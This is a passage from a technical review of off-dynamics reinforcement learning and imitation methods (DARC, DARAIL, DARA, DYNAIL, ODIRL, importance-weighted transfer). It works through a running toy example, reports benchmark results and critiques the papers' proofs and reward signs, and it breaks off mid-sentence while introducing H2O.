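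Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the violated assumption, since the best target policy uses a joint that the source lacks. This explains why DARC falls short of 8543, but it does not fully explain the fall from 6995 to 4133. A command to the disabled joint has no effect in the source but moves the leg in the target, so an accurate correction should penalize every nonzero command, and the policy should again learn to send zero. They say the policy learned an arbitrary value instead, which suggests the estimated correction was too weak or too noisy on this joint. They also tried coefficients of 1.5 and 2, which narrowed the gap in most cases but lowered the score in the target.

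### DARAIL: imitating the practice runs

Guo and colleagues' remedy, DARAIL (domain adaptation and reward augmented imitation learning), adds a second stage of training. It records 20 of DARC's runs in the source and uses them as demonstrations. A new policy then learns to produce the same sequences of states under the target's dynamics. The new policy copies only the states because copying the actions would just reproduce DARC's policy.

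Experience in the target is scarce, so the new policy also practises in the source. DARAIL weights each transition by ρ = p_target / p_source, the exponential of the correction. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a pair of successive states came from the new policy and not from DARC's runs, which is the reverse of AIRL's convention. The reward for the new policy is

R = −log D + ρ · (r + log D) = (1 − ρ) · (−log D) + ρ · r

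where r is the task reward. When the worlds agree about a transition, ρ is 1 and only the task reward remains. When the transition is impossible in the target, ρ is 0 and only the imitation reward remains.

In the running example, this reward corrects DARC's mistake. DARC chose A, so 90% of the recorded runs are successes. Suppose the new policy also starts with A. After weighting, half of its outcomes are successes, so a perfect D is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36 after a success and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 after a slip. A success has a weight of 0.56 and an R of 6.01, while a slip has a weight of 5 and an R of −0.73. A therefore earns an average of 5.34 in the source. The detour B has a weight of 1 and earns exactly 6, so the policy switches to B.

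The policy improves here by no longer imitating DARC. Most of the benefit comes from ρr, which averages 5 over source outcomes, A's true target value. But on the robots with a disabled source joint, both parts of the reward seem to matter. Half-Cheetah scored 6007 with the weighted task reward alone, 6402 with weighted imitation alone and 7067 with the full reward. The four-legged Ant scored 1463, 3239 and 5357, respectively.

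The main results for DARC and DARAIL are:

| Change and robot | DARC in source | DARC in target | DARAIL in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source joint disabled: Half-Cheetah | 6995 | 4133 | 7067 |
| Source joint disabled: Ant | 5197 | 4280 | 5357 |
| Source joint disabled: Walker2d | 3896 | 2669 | 4366 |
| Source joint disabled: Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 |
| Target gravity × 1.5: Half-Cheetah | 4897 | 653 | 4093 |
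| Target gravity × 1.5: Ant | 2170 | 1587 | 3472 |
| Target gravity × 1.5: Walker2d | 4130 | 257 | 4409 |
| Target gravity × 1.5: Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 |

DARAIL also beat DARC in ten of the twelve further comparisons, which used half gravity and two changed densities. DARC did better in two Ant tests, scoring 2058 in the target to DARAIL's 990 with half gravity, and 5961 to 5193 with 1.5 times the normal density. In the half-gravity test, DARC's source runs had scored only 348, so DARAIL had poor runs to imitate. Some of the printed figures need checking. For Ant, the mean scores of DARC and DARAIL under raised gravity are identical to those under halved density, and Half-Cheetah's DARAIL score at half gravity is 5485 in one table and 4093 in another.

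DARAIL needs no rewards from the target, but it needs more target transitions than DARC because its second stage keeps updating the classifiers. That stage takes one target step for every 100 source steps. To test whether the extra data explained DARAIL's improvement over DARC, Guo and colleagues gave DARC 50,000 target steps instead of 20,000 on the disabled-joint tasks. DARC's score went from 4133 to 4037 on Half-Cheetah and from 4280 to 4342 on Ant, so more data did not bring it up to DARAIL's level.

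The second stage also depends on DARC scoring well in the source. With the joint permanently disabled, DARC's source scores on Ant and Walker2d were so low that Guo and colleagues switched to disabling it 80% of the time. In another test, they imitated runs from a policy trained in the source without correction, and the result scored far lower in the target than that policy had in the source.

Their error bound for DARAIL has two parts, DARC's training error in the source and the imitation error. The imitation error includes how closely any policy could reproduce DARC's runs in the target, plus a sampling term

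(6W + 1) · Δ · √( log(4/δ) / 2m )

where W is the largest importance weight, Δ is the largest discriminator output, m is the number of demonstrations and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Their experiments clip weights at 100. With Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and each of the 20,000 state pairs in 20 full-length runs counted as an independent demonstration, the term is 6.3. The imitation distance it helps to bound can never exceed 2, so this bound is also too loose to use.

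The proof also has a gap. It assumes that an ideal DARC policy reproduces the target's best runs, and so sets the difference between the best target return and the best DARC return in the source to zero. Action C, which succeeds half the time in the source and nine times in ten in the target, is a counterexample. The best target return is 9, but DARC avoids C and earns 6 with the detour. A perfect imitator of DARC would also earn 6, and the bound doesn't account for the difference of 3. The algorithm can do better than its theory here because the weighted task reward ρr gives C its true value of 9.

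### DARA: correcting a fixed dataset

DARC and DARAIL both need to act in the two worlds. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, adapt the correction to offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only recorded transitions. DARA (dynamics-aware reward augmentation) starts from a large source dataset and a small target dataset. It trains the two classifiers on them and changes each source reward to

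r − η · ( log p_source − log p_target )

This is the usual correction with a coefficient η, since subtracting the source-over-target log ratio is the same as adding the target-over-source one. The target data keep their original rewards. An existing offline algorithm then trains on both datasets. Such algorithms already discourage actions that are rare in the data, but on their own they cannot detect when a common action's outcome has changed.

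The running example had 900 source tries and 100 target tries of action A. After a correction with η = 1, A's average reward over the pooled data is 0.9 · 8.63 + 0.1 · 5 ≈ 8.27. The learner still prefers A to B unless η exceeds about 7.9.

Liu, Zhang and Wang derive η in two ways. For methods without a dynamics model, η is the temperature, with the same role as α in the earlier derivation. For methods that train a policy inside a learned dynamics model, the penalty's coefficient is ηλ, where λ = γ · R_max / (1 − γ) and R_max is now the largest reward for a single step. This coefficient grows with the size of the rewards, as it should, because it converts nats to reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, though they treat λ as a setting to tune.

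The derivation with a dynamics model first bounds the loss by a multiple of √(KL/2). It then replaces the square root with η · KL + δ, where δ is a constant, so that the penalty becomes an average log-ratio. This replacement is valid for any positive η if δ is at least 1/(8η), so it doesn't determine η. It can also change which action scores highest. In the running example, with the reward range of 10 in place of λ, the square root gives A a score of 9 − 10 · √(0.368/2) ≈ 4.7. This is below B's 6, so the learner would choose correctly. After the replacement, it chooses correctly only if η is above about 0.82. The constant δ doesn't affect the choice because it lowers every action's score equally.

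Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, so any finite penalty comes from imperfect classifiers, as with DARC in MuJoCo.

The main experiments used two walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, with body masses that differed between source and target. Liu, Zhang and Wang kept only a tenth of a standard target dataset and added ten times as much source data. They ran six offline algorithms on data of four quality levels and averaged the results over five seeds. Correcting the source rewards raised the mean score in 44 of the 48 cases, though often only slightly. The largest gain was for the CQL algorithm on Hopper data from mixed medium and expert policies, where the normalized score rose from 53.6 to 99.7, compared with 98.7 using the full target dataset.

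Source data with corrected rewards can give better results than uncorrected source data but worse results than using none. On Hopper data from a medium policy's training history, CQL scored 9.6 with the small target dataset alone. Adding uncorrected source data reduced this to 1.4, and DARA's correction raised it only to 3.7.

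## Building the ratio into adversarial reward learning

DARC, DARAIL and DARA all start from a given reward. When only demonstrations from the source specify the task and the learner trains in the target, it must learn the reward and the policy together. Two methods do this by combining the transition log-ratio with adversarial imitation. DYNAIL (dynamics adapted imitation learning), by Liu and colleagues, adds the log-ratio to the policy's reward. ODIRL (off-dynamics inverse reinforcement learning), by Kang and colleagues, puts it inside the discriminator.

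### Why ordinary imitation gets stuck

The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the state, without interacting with the environment. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tests it on simulated robots whose link lengths and joint ranges differ from the expert's, and the cloned policies do poorly throughout. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, warn that imitation trained in a single environment can fail catastrophically when the dynamics change. They propose imitating several experts, each from an environment with different dynamics, but this doesn't help when demonstrations come from only one environment.

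An adversarial learner trains under the dynamics it will face. But AIRL moves the learner's occupancy μ_learner towards the expert's by reducing KL(μ_learner ‖ μ_expert). This divergence is very large if the learner spends time where the expert never went, but only modest if it skips places where the expert did go.

Suppose the expert in Kang and colleagues' maze spends half its time before the corner of the wall and half after it. A learner that stays before the corner, visiting those positions in the expert's proportions, has a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A learner that goes round the longer wall may match the expert 90% of the time but spend the other 10% in positions that appear in no demonstration. Its divergence is infinite, or about 1.9 if we clip the log-ratio of occupancies at 20. The learner that stays before the corner therefore has the lower divergence, which would explain why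 AIRL lingers there.

The correction solves only part of this problem. It penalizes pushing into the extra stretch of wall, but walking around the wall works the same way in both mazes, so its correction is zero. Neither DYNAIL nor ODIRL has a term that rewards the detour, so the learner has to rely on the learned reward generalizing to positions the expert never visited.

### DYNAIL's training loop

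Liu and colleagues start from the divergence derived earlier, with the target as the practice world and the source as the reference world. They then use the discriminator's logit in place of the unknown reward and the entropy bonus. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the target.
2. Train the discriminator D(s, a) to separate the demonstrations from these runs.
3. Train the transition classifier and the state-action classifier on the same two sets of data, with "source" as the positive class.
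4. Give each target transition the reward below.
5. Improve the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

reward = log D − log(1 − D) + η · [ logit(s, a, s′) − logit(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the usual difference of classifier logits, which estimates log p_source − log p_target. DYNAIL never runs anything in the source environment, which Liu and colleagues consider important because demonstrations are much easier to store than the environment that produced them.

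They treat η as a tunable setting, although their derivation fixes it. In the derivation, η is the temperature, and the objective is r − η log π + η · (log p_source − log p_target). The AIRL logit at that temperature is r/η − log π, so dividing the objective by η gives the logit plus the correction, log p_source − log p_target, with a coefficient of 1.

### Two classifiers with the same job

The discriminator and the state-action classifier solve the same problem on the same data, so with perfect fitting both have the logit log μ_expert(s, a) − log μ_learner(s, a). Liu and colleagues even give the two networks the same architecture and training settings. Writing logit(s, a) for both, the reward becomes

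reward = (1 − η) · logit(s, a) + η · logit(s, a, s′)

At η = 1, the other terms cancel, as described in the discussion of coverage, and only the transition classifier's logit remains, so one network would be enough instead of three.

Counts from the running example illustrate the cancellation. Suppose the expert chooses the risky push A in 950 of 1,000 source steps, and the learner chooses it in 500 of 1,000 target steps. Both choose the safe detour B in the remaining steps.

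| | A succeeds | A slips | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 855 | 95 | 50 |
| Learner's runs | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Discriminator logit | 0.642 | 0.642 | −2.303 |
| State-action logit | 0.642 | 0.642 | −2.303 |
| Transition logit | 1.230 | −0.968 | −2.303 |
| Estimated log-ratio | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0 |
| Reward at η = 1 | 1.230 | −0.968 | −2.303 |
| Reward at η = 8 | 5.344 | −12.234 | −2.303 |

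The η = 1 row repeats the transition logits. With η = 1, A averages 0.13 in the target and B gets −2.30, so the learner moves towards A, as the expert did. With η = 8, A averages −3.44 and the learner moves towards B.

### What a larger coefficient adds

The effect of η is easiest to see in the divergences. With ideal classifiers, DYNAIL minimizes

KL( μ_learner(s, a) ‖ μ_expert(s, a) ) + η · E_learner[ KL( p_target ‖ p_source ) ]

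At η = 1, the two terms add up to the divergence between whole transitions (s, a, s′). Above 1, the objective adds a further penalty for actions whose outcomes differ between the worlds, and the learner will match the expert somewhat less closely to avoid them. Below 1, the penalty for these actions is smaller than in plain imitation of transitions.

In the running example, each unit of η multiplies the odds of choosing A by exp(−0.511) = 0.6. An expert who chooses A 95% of the time then produces these learners:

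| η | Learner chooses A | Average reward in target | Divergence from expert when run in source | Divergence over whole transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5.05 | 0 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 92% | 5.08 | 0.01 | 0.478 |
| 4 | 71% | 5.29 | 0.30 | 0.664 |
| 8 | 24% | 5.76 | 1.73 | 1.854 |

A maximum-entropy learner trained in the target on the true reward would choose A 27% of the time, so an η of about 7.7 happens to give the right behaviour.

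The same setting does badly with action C, which succeeds 50% of the time in the source and 90% in the target. An expert choosing between C and B picks C 27% of the time. With η = 8, the learner picks C 2% of the time, but a learner trained in the target on the true reward would pick it 95% of the time.

When episodes can end early, a large η can also give the learner a reason to finish quickly, for example by falling over. In practice the correction averages zero or less at every step, so a large η can make the total reward negative. Most of Liu and colleagues' tasks avoid this problem because their episodes have a fixed length, but their humanoid episodes can end early.

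### Where the implementation departs from the ideal

Clipping and fitting errors keep the trained networks' outputs from cancelling exactly. Some of DYNAIL's advantage at η = 1 could come from these imperfections, for instance if clipping keeps the reward in a range that is easier to learn from. But that benefit would come from stabilizing adversarial training, and a single clipped classifier might provide it too.

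The printed discriminator also differs from the one in the theory. The theory uses an ideal D(s, a), which depends only on the state and action, but the paper's formula includes the log-ratio and therefore depends on the next state too. In a program that follows this formula, the discriminator's logit already contains the log-ratio once, and the reward adds it again, multiplied by η. The total coefficient is then η + 1 or η − 1, depending on the sign inside the discriminator. The formula's denominator also has log π where AIRL has π, and because log π can be negative, D is not guaranteed to be a probability. A reimplementation of DYNAIL should use a plain classifier for D, so that η is the log-ratio's total coefficient, as the reward formula implies.

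### Choosing the coefficient without a reward

Users of imitation methods have no true reward for tuning η, so Liu and colleagues select it without one. They train one policy for each candidate η, then train a new classifier on state, action and next state to separate the demonstrations from that policy's target transitions. The negative of the average logit on the policy's transitions estimates KL(learner ‖ expert) over whole transitions. They keep the η with the smallest estimate.

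They tested the rule on a four-legged robot with one crippled leg, using values of η from 0.5 to 1024, and report that policies with a smaller divergence also had higher returns. The rule takes little computation and needs no access to the source. But it is odd in theory, because it measures the same quantity that DYNAIL minimizes at η = 1. With ideal classifiers and a fully trained policy, no other value of η could give a smaller divergence. If another value does, the cause is the fitting, the clipping or the policy's training.

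In the ideal case, the rule's estimates for the running example would be the last column of the table above, so it would pick η = 1 even though η = 8 has a higher average target reward (5.76 versus 5.08). The rule evidently did better on the crippled robot, but that is one task. Training with the largest coefficients in the ablation is also hardly imitation any more. With the correction clipped at 5, a coefficient of 1024 allows a penalty of 5,120, compared with at most 20 from the discriminator.

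### How DYNAIL performed

For their main test, Liu and colleagues trained an expert on a four-legged robot, Ant, with joint gears modified so that it flips over less often, and recorded 40 trajectories. Learners then practised on the same robot with no, one or two crippled legs. The baselines were behaviour cloning and five methods that practise in the target:

- AIRL
- AIRL with a state-only reward
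- EAIRL, a variant of AIRL that also rewards the agent for keeping control over its future states
- GAIfO, which imitates pairs of successive states
- GWIL, which compares whole trajectories by the distances within each world

All the methods did well on the intact robot. The baselines got worse with one leg crippled, and with two they fell further behind DYNAIL. As a control, the intact robot shows that the baselines could learn the task and that the change in dynamics hurt them.

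Five further tasks gave the same ranking:

| Robot | What changes in the target |
|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | One joint ignores its commands |
| Half-Cheetah | An obstacle stands behind the robot |
| Seven-joint arm | One joint ignores its commands |
| Four-legged walker | Ground friction drops to a constant 0.1, the bottom of the source's range |
| Humanoid | An abdominal joint ignores its commands |

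The results are learning curves over 20 trials per method, compared with three seeds in the DARC experiments. All the trials use the same 40 demonstration trajectories, so the spread between them does not show how much the results depend on which demonstrations are used.

On the obstacle task, DYNAIL scored higher than a policy trained in the target environment with the true reward. That policy tended to run backwards and got stuck at the obstacle, while the demonstrations showed an expert running forwards. The demonstrations solved an exploration problem for DYNAIL, so this result is weak evidence of the correction's effect.

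None of the baselines is a single discriminator on state, action and next state, which is what DYNAIL reduces to at η = 1. GAIfO's discriminator doesn't take the action as input. The comparison therefore supports DYNAIL as a whole, but leaves open the main question of how much of the benefit comes from the log-ratio and how much from showing the discriminator the complete transition.

### A guarantee for the wrong world

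Let π̂ be the policy that DYNAIL learns and π* the best policy in the target. Liu and colleagues prove that

KL( μ_source^π̂ ‖ μ_expert ) ≤ KL( μ_source^π* ‖ μ_expert ) + O( γ/(1 − γ) · √ε* )

Here μ_source^π is the occupancy of policy π when it runs in the *source*, and ε* is the average of KL(p_target ‖ p_source) over the occupancy of π* in the target. Defining ε* through π* avoids the mistake in DARC's proof, because π* meets the constraint by definition. The user still has to choose η so that the constraint allows π*, without knowing π* in advance.

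The bound concerns how closely the learned policy matches the expert in the source environment, where nobody intends to run it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and add that they could extend the bounds to the target if the reward were available. Without that extension, the bound guarantees nothing about the policy's return in the target.

Divergence from the expert's occupancy in the source can even rank the wrong policy first. A perfect behaviour clone reproduces that occupancy exactly when run in the source, so its divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. Yet DYNAIL outperformed the behaviour cloning baseline in the target. The running example shows the same conflict, since raising η from 0 to 8 improves the target reward from 5.05 to 5.76 but increases the divergence in the source from 0 to 1.73.

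The size of the error term is also a problem. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Even if the constant in the O term were 1, the error term would exceed 20, the largest logit the discriminator can output, once ε* passed about 0.04 nats, and action A alone has a divergence of 0.511 nats.

### ODIRL: the ratio inside the discriminator

Kang and colleagues leave the policy's reward in AIRL's form and change how the discriminator learns it. Write x for the usual logit, f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s), and write

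Δ = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

The discriminator's logit is x for a transition from the learner and x + αΔ for a demonstrated transition, where Δ is the log-ratio and α is the correction coefficient. The policy then trains on x, so the log-ratio influences the policy only through the learned f. Setting α to zero recovers AIRL.

A pair of classifiers like DARC's estimates Δ, using source data from the learner's occasional runs in the demonstrator's world. At the rate used for the robots, one such run per 100 in the simulator, training with 5,000 simulator runs requires 50 of them. That may be practical, but the demonstrator's world is supposed to be the real one, and the first runs there come from an untrained policy. This might be acceptable with a robot arm, but it would not be with a car.

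The tests cover the maze, a Half-Cheetah with two disabled joints and a four-legged robot with disabled hind legs, with three random seeds. The baselines include AIRL, GAIL and I2L. GAIL is an earlier adversarial method that trains a policy without extracting a reusable reward. I2L was proposed in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. As Burnwal and colleagues describe it, I2L trains the learner to match a stand-in distribution of states, which a second network moves towards the expert's distribution. This lets the learner follow the expert as far as its own dynamics allow.

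The maze comparison with AIRL is the most informative because it shows why AIRL fails. The evidence for ODIRL is weaker than the evidence for DYNAIL because ODIRL was tested on two robots with three seeds, and it only roughly tied the uncorrected AIRL baseline described earlier on Half-Cheetah.

### The sign of ODIRL's reward

Kang and colleagues say that ODIRL gives higher rewards to demonstrated behaviour that does not exploit the differences between the two worlds. At first sight, the formula fits this description. If a demonstrated transition is unlikely in the target, Δ is negative, and adding it lowers the discriminator's output.

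But the policy's reward is x, and training adjusts x to make up for Δ. Let σ be the function that turns a logit into a probability, and take α = 1. Each demonstrated example pulls x up with strength 1 − σ(x + Δ), and each example from the learner pushes it down with strength σ(x). If the transition occurs equally often in both sets of data, the two balance when

1 − σ(x + Δ) = σ(x), which gives x = −Δ/2

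| Transition, equally common in both sets | Δ | Learned reward x |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely in the source | −2.30 | +1.15 |
| Equally likely in both worlds | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times as likely in the target | +2.30 | −1.15 |

Demonstrated transitions that are unlikely under the target dynamics receive more reward, which is the opposite of the verbal claim. This holds for any fixed amounts of data, equal or not, because a lower Δ strengthens the upward pull on the reward and raises the balance point.

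For a learner that practises in the target and tries to reproduce source behaviour, the correction derived earlier is log p_source − log p_target. The result here, −Δ/2, is half of that, so its sign is defensible if the aim is to match the demonstrator's world. The verbal claim describes a different aim, which is to discount the parts of a demonstration that the learner can't reproduce.

In the maze, the learner cannot make the expert's step down past the short wall. With Δ clipped at −5 and x starting at zero, each demonstration of that step pulls x up with strength 0.993, compared with 0.5 in AIRL. With the opposite sign, the strength would be 0.007, and the step would have almost no effect on training until x became strongly negative.

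The learner can never take that step, so the extra reward there can affect it only by spreading to other transitions. If f has AIRL's form, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), training can raise x by changing h or by raising g at the corner. Changing h only reshapes the reward and leaves the best policy the same. Raising g at the corner rewards the learner for waiting there, which is the behaviour that ODIRL is meant to correct.

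The term may do very little when both worlds can produce the same outcomes. Suppose the expert and the learner try action A equally often. With α = 0, the best x is +0.588 for a success and −1.609 for a slip. With α = 1, these become +0.978 and −1.999. A succeeds half the time in the target, so the changes of +0.39 and −0.39 average to zero there, and A's average reward stays the same. They cancel exactly because of the numbers in this example, but the average change is always close to zero when the dynamics differ only slightly.

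The reported gains could still be correct, since a program can differ from the formula in its paper and approximate networks may respond differently from ideal ones. But the gains are not evidence for the verbal explanation. The journal version by Kang, Liu and Wang, *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), repeats that explanation in its abstract, with "higher rewards to demonstration trajectories that do not exploit discrepancies", and links to a code repository. Anyone who uses that code should check the sign of the log-ratio in the discriminator's loss before relying on either the formula or the verbal explanation.

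A small experiment would also settle what the sign does in practice. One could train the discriminator with α set to 0, 1 and −1, and compare x for a demonstrated transition that the target forbids. Kang and colleagues include an ablation over α, but changing only the coefficient's size tests how strong the term should be, not which sign helps.

### A policy or a reusable reward

| | DYNAIL | ODIRL |
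|---|---|---|
| Where the log-ratio enters | The policy's reward | The discriminator's logit, for demonstrations only |
| Coefficient | η | α |
| Source data for the classifiers | Demonstrations | Includes the learner's own occasional source runs |
| Access to the demonstrator's world | None | One run per 30 or 100 target runs |
| Main product | A policy | A reward, with the policy trained alongside it |

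DYNAIL's reward is of little use once training ends, because it depends on the policy that the discriminator was comparing with the expert. If the two worlds were identical and the learner matched the expert perfectly, every logit would be zero, and a new policy trained on the frozen reward would learn nothing. Anyone who wants to retrain later, perhaps with a larger network, has to keep the demonstrations and repeat the whole procedure.

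ODIRL is meant to produce a reward that the user can keep, but the reward is specific to one pair of worlds. By the analysis above, it contains −Δ/2 wherever the demonstrations and the learner's data overlap, and Δ compares this source with this target. In a third world, that term would favour or discourage transitions for reasons that no longer apply. A state-only g limits the problem because it can't assign a value to an individual transition, but it may still include part of the term at states where the two worlds differ. A sensible check is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it in the target, and see whether that policy does as well as the one ODIRL trained alongside the reward.

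*ADAIL* (2020) offers another option when the user can vary the simulator's dynamics. It trains across many simulated worlds and prevents the discriminator from using information about the dynamics. A second output predicts the world's parameters from the discriminator's internal features, and training alters those features to make the prediction fail, so the discriminator has to classify behaviour by what the worlds have in common. The policy does receive the parameters, and policies that had them outperformed policies that had to infer them.

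*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares expert and learner by a Wasserstein distance in a learned representation of the state, so behaviour close to the expert's earns partial credit even when the two never coincide. It uses neither the ratio nor the family of worlds. The method did better than several baselines when the expert was a Half-Cheetah with a torso half the normal length. That test covers only one robot with one change, and it does not include DYNAIL or ODIRL under the conditions of their own tests. The ratio methods still need to be compared with this approach, because a distance that gives partial credit might avoid the trap at the corner of the maze without estimating the dynamics.

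## Reweighting demonstrations and transitions

DARC, DYNAIL and ODIRL all use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio itself can serve as an importance weight, as it does in DARAIL. It then multiplies each source transition's contribution to an average or a loss:

w(s, a, s′) = p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)

### What the weights recover

In the running example, a success of the risky push A has a weight of 0.556 and a slip has a weight of 5. The weighted average reward over source tries is

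0.9 · 0.556 · 10 + 0.1 · 5 · 0 = 5

which is exactly what A is worth in the target. Adding the logarithm left A at 8.63, ahead of the safe detour B at 6.

The result is exact because the source probabilities cancel. For any quantity f,

E_source[ w · f ] = Σ p_source · (p_target / p_source) · f = E_target[ f ]

provided that the source can produce every outcome the target can. The weight has no units, so it needs no correction coefficient either. Here are both methods on all five actions from the earlier examples:

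| Action | What changes from source to target | True target value | Logarithm added | Weighted by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success rate falls from 90% to 50% | 5 | 8.63 | 5 |
| B | Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Success rate rises from 50% to 90% | 9 | 4.49 | 9 |
| D | Success rate rises from 0% to 90% | 9 | −2.30 | 0 |
| E | Always lands on the right, with the same reward | 10 | −∞ | 10 |

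Weighting fails only on D, because the source data contain no successful tries of D to weight. D's average weight is 0.1 when it should be 1. This shortfall is a useful warning if the target data contain enough tries of D to estimate the ratio.

Weighting is also the better method for the archery task. DARC's average correction was the same for every angle, so it could not move the best angle from −0.8 degrees to 0. Weighting the outdoor shots would recover each angle's indoor value, and 10,000 weighted shots would be about as informative as 2,500 indoor shots.

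### The price in variance

That last figure is an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / E_source[ w² ]

For action A, the mean squared weight is 0.9 · 0.556² + 0.1 · 5² ≈ 2.78, so 1,000 source tries still have a usable effective sample size of about 360. But the weight of a whole run is the product of its transition weights. Over ten independent steps, the mean squared weight is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000, so a million runs have an effective sample size of only about 37.

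Most of the weight falls on runs that are rare in the source. In ten tries of A, four or more slips occur in 1.3% of source runs and 83% of target runs, so 1.3% of the data carry 83% of the total weight. Runs without slips make up a third of the source data, but each has a weight of only 0.003.

The effective sample size is only a rule of thumb, since the actual error also depends on the rewards. For a single try of A, the weighted reward has a standard deviation of 1.7, compared with 5 for a direct try in the target, because the heavily weighted slips earn nothing. If slips earned 10 and successes nothing, the weighted reward's standard deviation would be 15.

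*Truncation* replaces any weight above a cap with the cap. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. Suppose a learner estimates A's value by weighted least squares, which divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the total weight. With a cap of 2, the effective share of the data rises from 36% to 72%, but A appears to be worth 5/0.7 ≈ 7.1, so the learner chooses it over B. With a cap of 4, A appears to be worth 5.6 and the learner correctly chooses B.

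A better way to limit the variance is to weight transitions one at a time. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train their estimate of an action's value to match the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The *Bellman error* is the difference between the estimate and that sum. Weighting each squared Bellman error requires only that transition's ratio, so the mean squared weight stays at 2.78 however long the task is. Errors in the value of later states can still spread to earlier ones. The data also cover only the states that the source runs visited, and weighting cannot add states that only a good target policy would reach.

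### What weighted demonstrations represent

It is tempting to treat weighted demonstrations as if the expert had recorded them in the target. Multiplying the probability of a demonstrated run by its weights gives

p(s₀) · ∏ p_target(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π_expert(aₜ | sₜ)

Reweighting accounts for the new dynamics but leaves π_expert unchanged, so the weighted data represent the demonstrator's old policy run in the target environment. A demonstrator who knew the target dynamics might act quite differently.

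For example, if an expert chose A in 950 of 1,000 source steps, with 855 successes and 95 slips, the successes and slips each count as 475 after weighting. A therefore still makes up 95% of the choices. The weighted data correctly show that A fails half the time, but imitating them would still usually mean choosing A over B, even though B is worth more.

In behaviour cloning, weighting each step by the outcome of its action therefore leaves the ideal cloned policy unchanged, because the average weight given the state and action is 1, and makes the estimate noisier. Weighting a step by the transitions *before* it does change which states count most. This can help a small network that cannot fit the expert everywhere, but the target action in each state is still the expert's.

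The weights can seriously harm reward fitting. Suppose the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model and picks A 95.3% of the time. The log-odds of picking A are then 3, the difference between A's source value of 9 and B's of 6. The rewards for a slip and for B are fixed at 0 and 6, and R is the unknown reward for a success.

- Fitting the original demonstrations with source dynamics gives 0.9R − 6 = 3, so R = 10, which is correct.
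- Fitting the weighted demonstrations with target dynamics gives 0.5R − 6 = 3, so R = 18.

The second fit accounts for the expert's preference for A by overestimating the value of the prize. An agent trained on this reward in the target picks A 95.3% of the time, compared with 27% under the true reward. The reward should therefore be learned from unweighted demonstrations and the dynamics the demonstrator faced. The weights are useful afterwards, for estimating each action's value under that reward in the target.

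In Kang and colleagues' maze, every successful demonstration includes the step down past the short wall. That step is impossible in the learner's maze, where the wall is longer, so every successful demonstration would get a weight of zero, leaving nothing to learn from. The old policy would push against the longer wall at that point, but no run from the source maze can include this behavior.

Weighted demonstrations are more appropriate when the demonstrator acted with the target dynamics in mind. For example, an experienced driver in a crude simulator may drive as if in a real car. The driver's policy then already suits the target, and the weights emphasize the situations that a real car would produce.

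### From selecting samples to weighting them

Eysenbach and colleagues credit Lazaric's 2008 work for their importance-weighting baseline. But the method in *Transfer of Samples in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lazaric, Restelli and Bonarini, 2008) selects samples without a likelihood ratio. It first scores each source task by its *compliance*, the average probability that a model of that task gives to the few target samples. More compliant tasks contribute more samples. Within a task, the method draws samples by *relevance*, which is high when nearby target samples show similar outcomes. Relevance is also high when there are no target samples nearby, because there is then no evidence against the transfer.

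The missing denominator matters when outcomes are random. In the target, A is equally likely to succeed or slip, so a rule based only on target probability would keep both outcomes at the same rate. Nine in ten of the kept samples would still be successes, and A would still appear to be worth 9.

Ten years later, Tirinzoni, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Importance Weighted Transfer of Samples in Reinforcement Learning*, used the transition ratio itself. Their method builds on fitted Q-iteration, which turns value learning into a series of regressions:

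1. Fit a model of the target's reward, weighting each sample by the ratio of its reward's likelihoods in the two tasks.
2. Use that model as the first estimate of each action's value.
3. For every transition, compute the modelled reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.
4. Fit a new value estimate to these numbers, weighting each squared error by the transition ratio, and return to step 3.

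The method weights rewards and transitions separately, so it can use either part of a sample even when the other doesn't match the target task. With one joint weight, a source task with identical dynamics but a different goal would contribute almost nothing.

They estimate the ratios with Gaussian processes, which give an uncertainty with each prediction, and assume that all tasks draw states and actions from the same distribution. The sampling term in their error bound grows only with the fourth root of the mean squared weight, but it shrinks slowly, as N^(−3/16) in the number of samples N. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving this term takes about 40 times as much data.

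The experimental results were better than one would expect from that rate. In a navigation task with puddles, estimated weights did about as well as the true ones. In the most realistic test, the learner controlled a new water reservoir using 30 years of records from each of six others. It quickly beat the expert's policy and came close to the best achievable cost, while Lazaric and colleagues' method started well and then got worse. Tirinzoni and colleagues averaged each result over 20 runs, but these problems have only a handful of state variables, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on robots with a hundred.

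In early experiments on simulated robots, the DARC baseline weighted source samples by the exponential of the estimated correction. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it performed poorly and describe such weights as often numerically unstable. An error of 0.4 in the estimated correction changes a corrected reward by 0.4 but multiplies the weight by about 1.5.

In the later DARAIL experiments, the weighted task reward alone beat DARC on Half-Cheetah but did much worse than DARC on Ant.

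### Weights on value-learning errors

H2O, a method from Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, gives the best evidence that transition weights can work on robots. The learner has a fixed dataset from the target and can practise freely in an imperfect simulator, the source. H2O estimates w with the usual two classifiers and minimizes
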